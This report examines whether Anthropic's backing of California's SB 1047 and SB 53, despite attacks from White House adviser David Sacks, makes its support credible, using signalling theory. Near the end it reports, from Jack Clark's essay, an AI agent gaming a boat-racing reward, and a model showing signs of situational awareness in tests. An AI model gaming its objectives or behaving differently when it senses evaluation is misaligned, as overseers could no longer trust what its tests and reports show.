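# Political costs borne by safety-branded AI developers for backing regulation, and whether they make that support credible

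## The companies, officials and laws involved

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Some of these companies ask governments to regulate them, and outsiders have reason to be suspicious, because asking is easy and tends to earn goodwill. Suspicion is strongest toward safety-branded developers, which present concern about AI's dangers as their reason for existing or as what sets them apart. But asking sometimes hurts the company. Officials attack it, it loses contracts or access, or political groups spend money against its allies. These losses are political costs, and the question is whether a developer that bears them for backing binding law (a statute with legal penalties, rather than a voluntary pledge) has shown that it means what it says.

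Anthropic is the main case. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused it of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies*. Regulatory capture is the shaping of rules to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. The government took harsher action against the company in 2026, some of it over other disputes.

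### Anthropic

Former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic, which trains and sells the Claude models. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as shareholder returns. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes that purpose as making sure AI benefits everyone. Outsiders can learn little from the legal form alone, since such a company still has to satisfy investors and compete with rivals.

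Anthropic makes safety claims about both the risks of AI and its own conduct. In a July 2024 letter to a California legislator, Anthropic (2024) warned of large-scale misuse of future AI systems, for example in cyberattacks or the production of bioweapons, and of systems that act destructively on their own. It added that private companies lack adequate incentives to manage these risks, which is the premise of its case for regulation. As for its own conduct, Anthropic publishes a Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as the industry's first, under which it tests each generation of models for dangerous capabilities and adds safeguards as they appear. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) went further and wrote that there are risks the company will not take even when they would be profitable. The same statement put Anthropic's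 annual revenue rate at $7 billion, up from $1 billion nine months earlier, which makes the company one of the fastest-growing sellers of the technology it warns about.

Anthropic is the main case because no other safety-branded developer is known to have faced comparable political consequences for backing legislation. Few frontier developers took a position that might have exposed them to such consequences. When California debated its first frontier AI bill in 2024, Google and Meta wrote to its sponsor with objections and OpenAI said that regulation belonged to the federal government, according to a Reuters story in ThePrint. A year later, Anthropic was the first large AI company to back the successor bill, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. There is therefore no second company whose behaviour under the same pressure could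 be compared with Anthropic's.

### The White House in 2025

Two technology investors shaped the Trump administration's AI policy in 2025. One was David Sacks, a long-time Silicon Valley entrepreneur and co-founder of the investment firm Craft Ventures, who was appointed AI and cryptocurrency "czar" in December 2024. He served as a special government employee, a status that limits work to 130 days in any twelve months. On 26 March 2026 he announced that he had used up those days and was leaving the post, according to The Straits Times' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down*. He became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and said he would keep helping with the AI policy framework that the White House had released the week before.

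Sriram Krishnan was the White House's senior policy adviser for AI and helped write the AI Action Plan, the administration's main strategy document. Zakrzewski (2026), in the Washington Post report *Top Trump AI/Data Center adviser to leave the White House*, called the policies Krishnan shaped "pro-industry". Krishnan planned to leave at the end of June 2026 to start an outside institution for technology policy, as Constantin (2026) also reported in *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*.

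The administration wanted faster permits for data centres and power plants, wider use of AI in federal agencies, and fewer rules. In its response to the Action Plan, Anthropic praised the permitting and adoption measures and the support for safety research, and it shared the administration's worry about a patchwork of state laws. But it wanted the federal government to require developers to publish how they test for and manage catastrophic risks. It also wanted to keep Nvidia's H20 chips out of China, while Sacks presided over a loosening of the chip restrictions. If Anthropic was penalised for its views on chip exports, that was not a cost of backing regulation of itself.

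### SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024

State senator Scott Wiener wrote California's Senate Bill 1047 to prevent catastrophes caused by AI models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the bill would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training began, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and created a state board to issue guidance. Fines for a model that caused serious harm would have been up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30 per cent for a repeat offence.

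Anthropic's position shifted during the summer but never became unqualified support. In its July letter, the company said it did not support the bill "in its current form". It would support the bill if the legislature adopted all of its amendments, and might or might not if the legislature adopted only some. Anthropic mainly objected to enforcement before any harm had occurred. It argued that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked, so a state agency that prescribed them would probably get some wrong. It proposed deterrence instead. Companies would write and publish their own safety plans, the state would punish lies about them, and a company whose poor plan contributed to a catastrophe would share the liability.

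The legislature adopted some of the amendments. On 21 August 2024 Amodei wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill was now about halfway between the original and Anthropic's version, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added, "we are not certain of this" (Anthropic, 2024). He welcomed the duty to be honest about safety plans and the link between those plans and liability, but still worried about how auditors and the attorney general might use their powers. The letter was not a full endorsement, but it was more favourable to the bill than Anthropic's July letter.

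Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that a threshold based on size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

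### The federal moratorium, which the Senate removed in 2025

Republicans in Congress then tried to stop state AI laws altogether. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill, with a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. This was a form of preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Unusually, Congress offered no federal rules to replace the state ones. By Tene's count in *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine*, the moratorium would have stalled more than 1,000 state bills. The Senate's milder version would have barred states that regulated AI from drawing on a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure (Reuters, in Insurance Journal, 2025).

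Large technology companies had pushed for the ban, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium*, while many governors and state attorneys general opposed it. Anthropic also opposed it, as "too blunt an instrument". Amodei argued that it would have blocked any state action while Washington did nothing. He wrote that "many other organizations" had taken the same view, which Nextgov paraphrased as many other AI companies. Amodei's wording is safer to repeat because the large technology companies had supported the ban.

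On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina casting the only vote to keep it. The margin overstates support for Anthropic's side, because it reflects the collapse of a compromise as well as opposition to the moratorium. Days earlier, Senator Ted Cruz had been working with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican opponent of the moratorium, on a deal to shorten it to five years and exempt certain state laws, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*. Cruz said that President Trump had called the deal "a terrific agreement" and that it would have passed easily had Blackburn not withdrawn, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*. After she withdrew, even Cruz voted to strike the moratorium.

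### SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025

After his veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and other experts for advice. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, led the group, which reported in June 2025. Wiener built Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on its recommendations. After the report came out, Anthropic announced that Cuéllar would join the company as its first chief global affairs officer. Critics will bring this up, but it is no evidence about how he and his colleagues wrote the report.

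*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, contains the act's full text. The act defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates.

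Every frontier developer must:

- publish a short report with each new model;
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury;
- refrain from false statements about catastrophic risk, and from retaliation against safety staff who report dangers.

A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The developer must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and regularly send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

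Only the attorney general can seek the civil penalty, which applies only to large frontier developers and is at most $1 million per violation. At the revenue rate Amodei reported that October, Anthropic made $1 million in sales about every 75 minutes.

According to the Assembly committee, the legislature narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million and dropping independent audits that were to start in 2030. It made the last of these changes on 5 September 2025, and Anthropic (2025) endorsed the narrowed version on 8 September. Three days later, Anthropic was the only frontier developer the committee listed as a supporter. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic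 Risk* (2025). The act keeps the computing threshold that Newsom had criticised a year before.

It also resembles what Anthropic had asked for in July 2024:

| Provision | SB 1047 in July 2024 | Anthropic's request | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the safety plan | Must give "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe | Company decides | Company decides, within a list of topics |
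| New regulator | Frontier Model Division | None | None |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
| Whistleblower rules for contractors | Yes | No | No |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Yes | No | No |

This does not prove that Anthropic wrote the law, since the experts' report and a good deal of industry lobbying came in between. The match is also incomplete. Anthropic described liability after a catastrophe as the core of its 2024 proposal, and SB 53 has no such rule. In September 2025, the company listed improvements it still wanted, including a better way to decide which models to cover, more detail about tests, and power for regulators to update the rules, but it did not mention liability. Anthropic may have concluded that liability could not pass, but its endorsement does not explain the omission.

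### Meaning it and meaning well

Throughout 2025, Anthropic has broadly maintained that it wants binding transparency rules for the largest developers, from Congress if possible and from the states if Congress does not act. This report tests that position, because supporting "regulation" in general would be too easy a standard to meet and supporting every bill would be too hard.

Whether a developer means its support for a law is a separate question from whether its motive is public-spirited, though people confuse the two. A developer means its support if it wants the law enacted and will act on that wish even when doing so hurts its own interests. Its motive is the reason it wants the law. Three hypothetical developers illustrate the difference. A sincere developer backs a law for its effect on safety. A capture-seeking developer backs the same law because it will hurt competitors. A brand-building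 developer backs it to improve its reputation and does not much care whether it passes.

Suppose the brand-building, sincere and capture-seeking developers all face heavy political damage for supporting a law. The brand-building developer should withdraw its support once the damage exceeds the value of the reputation. The sincere developer may well keep supporting the law. So may the capture-seeking developer, whose support is genuine but self-interested, if it expects to gain more from the law than it loses from the attacks.

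Sacks accused Anthropic of wanting regulation for bad reasons, not of secretly opposing it. Anthropic's defenders therefore can't refute him by proving that the company suffered serious political harm for its position, though such proof would answer a critic who thinks the support is only public relations.

Anthropic's own statements are also consistent with both a safety motive and a commercial one, and a company can have both. When it endorsed SB 53, it argued that, without a legal duty, developers could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete, and that the law would create "a level playing field". It also wrote that the bill would formalise practices it already followed. A company worried about safety would want such a law because it stops rivals from gaining by being careless, but the law would also help Anthropic protect its market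 share, since rivals would have to take on work that Anthropic had already done.

How much Anthropic's motive matters depends on who is asking. A legislator's aide can judge fairly well whether the company will still back a bill after the next attack from Washington without knowing the motive. A prospective employee probably needs to know it, since it will determine what the company does on questions that no statute covers.

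## What a cost must do to make a statement credible

People outside Anthropic can't observe why it backed SB 53, so they have to infer the reason from what the company said and did. Since the 1970s, economists and political scientists have studied the general problem, in which one party has information that another wants and a reason to distort it. They ask when words alone can inform the listener, and how large a cost must be before the listener learns anything more from it.

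### When words alone inform

Cheap talk is a statement that costs the speaker nothing to make, whether or not it is true. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that it can still carry information. In their model, an informed sender gives a message to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. The message can be more informative when their preferences are more similar. If both want the same outcome, the sender can reveal everything and be believed, but if one's gain is the other's loss, the receiver can learn nothing (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes). Between these extremes, the sender divides the range of possible facts into intervals and truthfully reports only which interval the truth lies in.

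Suppose, for example, that the danger from AI lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A developer knows the true value, and a legislature wants a law exactly as strict as the danger warrants. The developer wants the law to be 0.1 stricter than that, perhaps because strict laws hurt its competitors. The legislature can't trust an exact figure, since the developer would name one that was too high. But the developer can credibly say whether the danger is above or below 0.3. If it says "below", the legislature sets the strictness at 0.15, the middle of that range. If it says "above", the legislature sets it at 0.65. A developer that knows the danger is 0.2 wants a strictness of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it has no reason to lie. If the developer wanted the law to be at least 0.25 stricter than the danger warrants, nothing it said would be informative.

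If the developer instead wanted a law 0.1 too lax, the dividing line would move from 0.3 to 0.7. "The danger is high" would then mean a danger of at least 0.7, a more precise warning than the same words from a developer that wanted strict laws. Anthropic's warnings about AI are therefore somewhat informative even if they cost nothing to make, but how informative they are depends on whether Anthropic gains or loses from strict laws, which Sacks and Anthropic disagree about.

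### How a cost sorts speakers

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains how a costly action can convey information that words can't. In its simplest example, an able worker produces 2 and a less able worker produces 1, but employers can't tell them apart. They pay 2 to anyone with enough schooling and 1 to everyone else. Schooling adds nothing to what a worker produces, but each unit costs the less able worker 1 and the able worker one half. If employers require more than one unit but less than two, the less able worker would have to spend more than 1 to earn an extra 1, so he doesn't enrol. The able worker does, because he spends less than 1 for the same gain. Employers are then right to treat schooling as a sign of ability. If they required less than one unit, everyone would enrol, and if they required more than two, nobody would.

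Schooling sorts the two workers in Spence's model because it costs them different amounts. A political attack is unlikely to sort developers this way, since losing a government contract hurts a sincere developer about as much as an insincere one. *Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 2000) offers a closer parallel by letting the sender in Crawford and Sobel's model burn money as well as talk. Burning a dollar costs every sender a dollar, so it can sort senders only if some gain more than others from the receiver's response. Political costs likewise sort developers by how much they want the law.

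Kartik's *A Note On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* identifies an error in Austen-Smith and Banks's main theorem and proves that if cheap talk (statements that are free to make) can't influence the receiver when the sender is unable to burn money, it can't when the sender is able to either. Applied loosely to AI companies, this means a developer's losses may be informative in themselves, but they don't make its free statements believable if its interests are too far from the public's.

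*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) applied the idea to states that threaten one another. Leaders can show that a threat is serious by sinking costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive whether or not war follows. They can also tie their hands by making the threat in public, so that voters will punish them if they back down. The economist Thomas Schelling had proposed tying hands in the 1950s as a way to make commitments credible (Reiter, 2025, *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*). In the equilibria of Fearon's models, where neither side could do better by acting differently, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal.

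A developer that backs a law sinks a cost if it loses a contract over the endorsement. It also ties its hands if the endorsement is public, because a later reversal would look hypocritical. The sunk cost is evidence of how much the developer wanted the law when it accepted the cost. Tied hands give the developer a new reason to keep its word, even if it never cared about the law.

Developers can also weaken their own commitments. In early 2026 Anthropic loosened its safety policy, committing only to match competitors' safety efforts rather than exceed them, according to The Next Web. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Because a company can rewrite its own pledge, the pledge binds it only to the extent that customers, staff or officials punish it for the change.

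### Four kinds of cost, and two release decisions

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two signals differ both in when the cost falls and in whether it depends on the sender's later conduct. A sunk cost falls immediately and whatever happens, while the cost of tied hands falls later and only if the sender breaks his word. Two more combinations are possible. Instalment costs fall later and whatever happens. Reducible costs fall immediately, but the sender can offset them by keeping his word. Quek's example of an instalment cost is the upkeep of a nuclear base that the United States has built abroad to show that it will defend its host, while the cost of building the base is sunk. His example of a reducible cost is the effort of packing for someone who threatens to move out after a quarrel and has already packed, which makes leaving easier.

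Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper for CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does keeping one's word change the cost? | Examples from AI in *Decoding Intentions* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, only those who break their word pay | Public commitments to test models; policy statements |
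| Sunk costs | At once | No | Licensing requirements; large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later, often repeatedly | No | Continuing verification of AI systems; tools that account for chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At once | Yes, keeping it offsets some of the cost | Investment in more interpretable models; work on AI standards |

Reducible costs matter most for Anthropic's support of SB 53, because a law requiring rivals to do the safety work Anthropic already does would offset some of what that work had cost Anthropic. This makes it more believable that Anthropic wanted the law, whatever its motive.

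Imbrie, Daniels and Toner define costly signals as "statements or actions for which the sender will pay a price" if they go back on their word. That fits tied hands better than sunk costs, which the sender bears even if they keep their word. This case is better suited to a broader definition, under which a signal is costly if an actor who lacked the quality in question would lose too much by sending it.

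Imbrie, Daniels and Toner also compared two decisions about releasing language models. OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023 with a "system card", a document describing the model's risks and the company's tests. Researchers received it well, but Imbrie, Daniels and Toner thought it did less to show OpenAI's commitment to safety because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier overshadowed it. OpenAI had meant ChatGPT to be a low-key research preview, but its success alarmed competitors, and Google created a "green lane" to get products through its safety and ethics reviews faster. They concluded that actions a company never meant as signals can drown out the ones it did.

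They judged Anthropic more favourably. It had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a similarly capable product, giving up revenue it might have earned in the meantime. They classed this as an instalment cost that made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible, and wrote that Anthropic's motive was to promote industry norms rather than to recoup the losses through a larger market share.

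That last judgement goes further than the evidence. The delay is supposed to be evidence of Anthropic's motive, so an interpretation of the delay can't assume that motive. Much of what outsiders know about the delay also comes from Anthropic. According to NDTV, Amodei said in 2026 that the company had an early version of Claude before ChatGPT came out in 2022, held it back to avoid starting a race, and lost a market lead as a result. His account is plausible, and Claude did not come out until March 2023. But a company with an unfinished product could tell a similar story, and outsiders could not easily check how ready Claude was or how much Anthropic expected to lose.

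Toner was on OpenAI's board when the paper came out. She said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* relayed a similar account from The New Yorker. The paper's praise for Anthropic ran against the interests of a company she helped govern, so by Crawford and Sobel's reasoning it is a little more informative than the same praise from an Anthropic director.

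Whether costs persuade people is a separate question from whether they should. Quek tested the first question in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults. Each read that one country had threatened another with war over territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated how likely the first country was to follow through. When the cost was sunk, tied to backing down or spread over instalments, a cost of 10 persuaded people but a cost of 2 did so no more than a cost of 0. Only reducible costs made a difference at a level of 2. In an earlier experiment by Quek, players who received a threat were just as likely to give in whether or not the other side had sunk a cost. Quek's participants judged anonymous countries rather than companies, but his results suggest that the public will ignore small political costs and notice large ones, though neither reaction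 is a good guide to what the cost shows about the developer.

### A decision rule for the developer

A simple rule is enough to work out what a cost does show. A developer backs a law publicly if

qV + R > C

Here q is how much the developer's backing raises the law's chance of passing, so q is 0.05 if the endorsement adds five percentage points. V is what the law is worth to the developer, whether it cares about lives, profits or both. R is the reputational gain from backing the law, and C is the political cost the developer expects. The rule simplifies by treating a company as a single person who knows these amounts, when in fact executives disagree and guess badly.

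Suppose, again with invented numbers, that q is 0.05 and R is $20 million for every developer. A sincere developer values the law at $1 billion, so it gains 0.05 × $1 billion + $20 million = $70 million from backing it. An insincere developer cares only about its reputation and values the law at nothing, so it gains $20 million.

- If C is $10 million, both developers back the law, and an observer learns nothing from the endorsement.
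- If C is $40 million, only the sincere developer backs it.
- If C is $100 million, neither does, and the sincere developer looks the same as the insincere one.

The cost therefore has to be above the insincere developer's gain and below the sincere developer's gain. Writing V₁ and R₁ for the insincere developer and V₂ and R₂ for the sincere one, the condition for separation is

qV₁ + R₁ < C < qV₂ + R₂

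Silence is weak evidence of insincerity when the political cost of speaking up is high. Some developers that stayed out of the debate over SB 53 may have wanted the law, but not enough to fight the White House over it. Their silence doesn't prove that they opposed regulation, though some of them said they did.

The range of costs that separates the two developers also shrinks when the endorsement has less effect on the bill's chances of passing. If q is 0.01 rather than 0.05, the sincere developer's gain falls to $30 million, and only a cost between $20 million and $30 million separates them. Endorsing a bill that is bound to pass is therefore weak evidence of sincerity, however much trouble it causes the developer, and endorsing a doubtful bill early is stronger evidence.

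Reputation has the opposite problem if the public starts to reward developers for sounding responsible. R then rises for everyone, and a cost that used to deter insincere developers no longer does. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) raises the general concern that the meaning of signals of good intent can shift over time as people respond to perverse incentives.

The insincere developer in this example is a brand-builder. If a capture-seeking developer's V is as high as a sincere one's, no value of C can distinguish them.

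### How far to change one's mind

Even a cost in the right range rarely settles whether a developer is sincere, because nobody knows the exact values of q, V, R and C. It is better to ask how often sincere and insincere developers would each behave as this one did. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 of 100 developers are sincere, and that 80% of the sincere ones and 60% of the insincere ones would endorse a certain law. Then 40 sincere and 30 insincere developers endorse it, so seeing an endorsement raises the chance that a developer is sincere only from 50% to 40 out of 70, or 57%.

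Now suppose that 70% of the sincere developers and only 20% of the insincere ones would keep backing the law after officials attacked them for it. Then 35 sincere and 10 insincere developers would persist, and the chance that a developer that persists is sincere would be 35 out of 45, or 78%. Fewer sincere developers persist than endorse the law, but persistence is much stronger evidence of sincerity. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the sincere and insincere rates, which is 1.3 for endorsement and 3.5 for persistence. Supporters of a company tend to argue that a sincere company would have done what it did, but the calculation also depends on how likely an insincere company would have been to do the same.

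People who start with different estimates of how many developers are sincere can interpret the same behaviour correctly and still disagree about the company. A sceptic who thinks that only 20 of the 100 developers are sincere, for example, should put the probability that the company is sincere at 25% after the endorsement and 47% after the persistence.

The 20% figure is based on the assumption that all insincere developers are brand-builders. Suppose instead that half are brand-builders, 20% of whom would persist, and half are capture-seekers, who would persist as often as sincere developers do. Then 22.5 of the 50 insincere developers persist on average, and the 78% falls to 61%. Someone who takes Sacks's accusation seriously should use the lower figure.

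Nobody can measure these rates, since there are only a few frontier developers and no independent record of which ones are sincere. The numbers are still useful for checking whether an argument is consistent and for avoiding counting evidence twice. If one official attacks a company five times over the same statement, and the company stands by it each time, that is closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

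### Four tests of a political cost

A loss counts as C in the decision rule only if the developer foresaw it, could have avoided it and did not recover it. To make a statement credible, the loss must also be large enough to have deterred an insincere developer.

A developer decides whether to endorse a law based on the cost it expects, not the cost it eventually pays. Suppose the sincere and insincere developers from before, with gains of $70 million and $20 million, each think there is a 5% chance that officials will respond to an endorsement with an attack that costs $200 million. The expected cost is $10 million, which is less than either gain, so both endorse the law. If the attack comes, sympathetic observers may take the losses as proof that the developer acted on principle. But the insincere developer would have taken the same gamble, so the attack shows almost nothing about why the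 developer endorsed the law.

The developer's next decision shows more, because the developer now knows what its position costs. Suppose that continuing to support the law will cost another $40 million. An insincere developer will drop its support to avoid that cost, while a sincere one will pay it. The $200 million is irrelevant to this decision because the developer can't recover it either way.

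Continued support for the law is weaker evidence of sincerity in two situations. If officials would keep punishing the developer even after it withdrew its support, then continuing brings no extra punishment. If withdrawing support would damage its reputation, say by $30 million, the insincere developer has $50 million at stake rather than $20 million, so it too will keep supporting the law.

**Was it voluntary?** The developer must have been able to avoid the loss by not backing the law. If officials would have punished it anyway, for example because of its views on chip exports or its executives' politics, then backing the law didn't cause the loss, and the loss doesn't show how much the developer wants the law. A developer that gives up money over a different principle has still shown commitment to that principle, and an observer may reasonably think somewhat better of its character. When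 officials have several grievances, the relevant loss is the part the endorsement added, and often nobody will be able to say exactly how large that part was.

**Did the developer recover the cost?** Suppose a company loses a $50 million contract and gains $45 million in sales to customers who admire its stand. Its net loss is $5 million, which might not deter anyone. If the developer expected the new sales, they belong in R and make its decision less impressive. If they came as a surprise, it was still willing to lose $50 million when it made its choice. Companies have little reason to say which it was, so an observer usually has to look at whether similar stands had paid off before. The developer recovers reducible costs only if the law passes, so they show that it wants the law to pass but not why.

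A cost would deter an insincere developer only if it exceeded what the developer expected to gain. Critics sometimes compare the cost with the company's size instead. At the revenue rate that Amodei reported in October 2025, $10 million was about half a day's sales for Anthropic, which makes a loss of that size sound trivial. But it should have deterred an insincere developer that expected only $5 million in goodwill from an endorsement. Even a loss of hundreds of millions is weak evidence of sincerity if the developer expected to gain more than that from its stand.

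This test also depends on whether an insincere developer could have earned the same credit while giving up less. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* calls this "fakeability", meaning how hard it is to send a signal convincingly without doing the thing it stands for. A developer could endorse a bill in public and lobby in private to weaken or delay it. It would then gain the reputation while avoiding much of the law's burdens, and it might also placate officials. So an observer should also look at the company's letters to legislators, its lobbying disclosures and the groups it funds.

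## Establishing the record: the October 2025 dispute

Applying these tests to Anthropic requires knowing who said what, and when. An attack counts as a political cost of backing SB 53 only if the endorsement helped cause it and the company could have foreseen it, and judging either depends on the order of events. Most of the record is public. Jack Clark's essay, Sacks's posts and Amodei's statement are available in their authors' own words, and Bloomberg's reports on them are timestamped. The less certain parts are accounts of White House meetings from unnamed sources.

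### The build-up, May to September 2025

Sacks set out his case against Anthropic in *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside, US Steel*, an episode of All-In, the podcast he hosts with three other technology investors. The episode probably came out on 30 or 31 May 2025. Its notes link to an article that Semafor published on the evening of 30 May, and Freedom Bunker, a partisan site, dates the episode to May.

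Sacks granted that people had legitimate worries about AI, including that a superintelligence might escape human control, but he complained that Anthropic exaggerated them to win headlines. His example was a forecast that half of white-collar jobs would disappear within two years. Amodei had made a milder forecast, that AI could eliminate half of *entry-level* white-collar jobs within one to five years (Albergotti, 2025, *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*). Sacks also said that an early Anthropic warning about bioweapons had been "discredited", but did not say by whom.

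Sacks went on to say that there was "an agenda here that people should be concerned about", by which he meant regulating computing power, first by national governments and then internationally. He attributed the agenda to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members worry about AI, and its main funder in this field was Open Philanthropy, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz financed. Holden Karnofsky, who had run Open Philanthropy, is married to Amodei's sister, another of Anthropic's founders. Anthropic had also hired Tarun Chhabra and Elizabeth Kelly, who had worked on AI policy under President Biden. These ties are real, but they were the only evidence Sacks offered that the company and the funders were working to a common plan.

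In the episode, another host, Chamath Palihapitiya, suggested that Anthropic's warnings tended to coincide with its fundraising, and asked whether its leaders believed them only when they were raising money. Sacks replied, "I think they believe it all the time", though he allowed that the company might time its press releases for the fundraising. In May he thought the fear was sincere but the policy was wrong. The quotation comes from a machine transcript that numbers the speakers instead of naming them. Speaker 1 answers to Sacks's name in the opening seconds, and Freedom Bunker attributes the "agenda" remark to Sacks by name, but anyone relying on his exact words should check them against the recording.

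Albergotti's Semafor article described the same quarrel from inside the White House. Two people familiar with the matter told him that Anthropic was lobbying members of Congress against preempting state AI laws. He reported that the lobbying had angered the administration's AI staff, who also complained at a meeting about Anthropic's hiring of Biden officials and were annoyed by Amodei's forecast about jobs. Ben Buchanan, a former Biden official who advised Anthropic, had opposed the administration's deal to send advanced chips to Gulf states. Anthropic declined to comment. Albergotti's sources were anonymous, but Sacks complained on the podcast about two of the same hires, so the account of the hiring complaints does not rest on those sources alone.

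The anger did not yet extend to government purchasing. The Pentagon made an agreement with Anthropic in July, and in August the company offered its models to federal agencies for $1. But in early September, Amodei was absent from a dinner Trump gave for the heads of Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and other technology companies, according to Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) noted that he had also publicly supported Kamala Harris for president.

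Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September. Nine days later, Albergotti (2025) reported another grievance in *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use*. Two senior officials told him that Anthropic had turned down requests from contractors working for federal law enforcement because its usage policy forbids domestic surveillance. The policy limited how the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement could use Claude. The officials suspected Anthropic of enforcing its rules selectively for political reasons. OpenAI's policy forbade only "unauthorized" monitoring, which left room for lawful surveillance. This dispute was about Anthropic's control over its own product, not whether states should regulate AI.

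Anthropic endorsed SB 53 more than three months after Semafor's first article, so it had had time to learn that its support for state regulation irritated the White House. It could expect some hostility, though not necessarily a public accusation from the president's AI adviser. The October attack is hard to interpret because officials already had several other complaints.

### 13 October: Clark's essay

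Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads its policy work, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* in his newsletter on Monday 13 October. He had given it as a speech weeks earlier at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley. Clark (2025) began with a child who is afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds they are only clothes on a chair. With AI, he wrote, the light has come on and the shapes are creatures. In the sentence journalists quoted most, he called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

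Clark was optimistic about how far the technology would go. For a decade he had watched AI systems gain new abilities as developers gave them more data and computing power, and he saw no technical barrier ahead. He compared building these systems to growing something, because developers set the conditions and a system emerges that they don't fully understand.

Clark also gave several reasons for being "deeply afraid." In 2016 he and Amodei had written about an AI system that learned to play a boat-racing video game. It learned to score more by circling through the same targets, crashing and catching fire, than it could by finishing the race, and Clark thought language models might similarly pursue the wrong goal. Anthropic's tests of its new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had shown more signs of situational awareness, meaning that the model sometimes behaved as if it knew it was an AI tool. AI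 was also starting to write parts of the software used to build the next AI systems.

Clark's policy proposals were modest by comparison. He wanted AI companies to tell the public what worried them and to listen to the response, and he wanted the public to force companies to publish information about jobs, mental health, child safety and AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. He did not mention SB 53 or any other bill, or propose that governments license AI models.

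Sacks had some grounds for calling this fear-mongering. Clark wrote that the best chance of getting AI policy right was to tell far more people what the labs were worried about. He also predicted a crisis, which he said "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things". A sceptical reader could take that as a plan to use public alarm. His imagery also went further than his argument. He wrote that he was "sure" the pile of clothes was coming to life, but in a preamble he said his policy ideas did not depend on whether AI systems were conscious, only on the fact that nobody could fully explain or predict them.

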